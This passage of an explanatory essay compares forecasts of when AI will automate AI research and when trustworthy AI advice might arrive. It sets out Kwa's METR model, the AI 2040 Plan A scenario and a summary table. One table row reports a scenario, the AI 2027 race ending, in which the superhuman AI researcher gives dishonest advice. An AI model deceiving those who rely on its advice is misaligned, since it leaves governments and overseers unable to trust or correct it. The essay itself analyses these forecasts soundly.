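R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

When AI does half the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. When AI does 99 per cent, the effect is a hundredfold increase. But extra labour has diminishing returns, which depend on α. If α is 0.25, within the range Kwa allows, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only about 3.2 times. Most of the remaining growth has to come from compute (C), which Kwa expects to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Better software then raises the share of tasks AI can do (f), which speeds up research further.

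In Kwa's median simulation, automation of AI research passes 99 per cent in 2032, and most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa made several assumptions that should delay automation, including that AI never does all of the research and that progress is limited by the tasks left to people. He believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

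The model does not cover what happens after research is automated, and it has no separate measure of research taste. It therefore supports the lag argument's claim that research automation may come soon, but does not estimate when good advice will arrive. If the last 1 per cent of tasks included choosing which problems to work on, AI could pass Kwa's threshold while research still depended on people for some of the hardest judgments.

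### A delay on purpose

In July the AI Futures Project published its preferred scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the United States and China make a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

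Such a decade would leave time for the seven-year test, and for developers to score five-year forecasts and train later systems on the results. But the economy would still grow very fast, so governments would face many difficult decisions before the test was finished.

The plan also depends on a decision that people must make before the decade begins. In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the American government realises in the late 2020s that it has lost control of the race. Analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone, so a "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes joint regulation and China agrees. In this scenario, the president must choose just as AI is becoming powerful, without an AI adviser that has passed any long test. Good AI advice, if it came early, could help most with this negotiation.

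### The forecasts side by side

| Scenario or model | Main milestone and date | Time from research automation to expert-level advice | Is the interval argued or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superhuman AI Researcher, August 2027 | 3 to 4 months, but the advice is dishonest | Partly argued, from better training and faster research |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Superhuman AI Researcher, August 2027 | About 6 months, with honest advice | Partly argued, and also depends on solving alignment |
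| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, mid-2028 | Probably under a year | Assumed, through a "very rough" conversion |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland | Automated Coder, mid-2030 | Probably under three years | Assumed, through the same conversion |
| METR's simpler model | 99 per cent of AI research automated, 2032 | Not modelled | Neither |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Superintelligence, 2040 | Long enough to test an adviser for years | Chosen by treaty, not predicted |

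None of these has expert-level advice arriving before automated research. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI Futures Project produced every row except METR's, and Kwa based METR's model on the project's. The order in *AI 2027* also follows from the fictional company's choice to train its systems to speed up AI research first. Real companies have similar incentives, but a government or company that put comparable effort into forecasting and policy advice could change the order. None of the scenarios explores that possibility.
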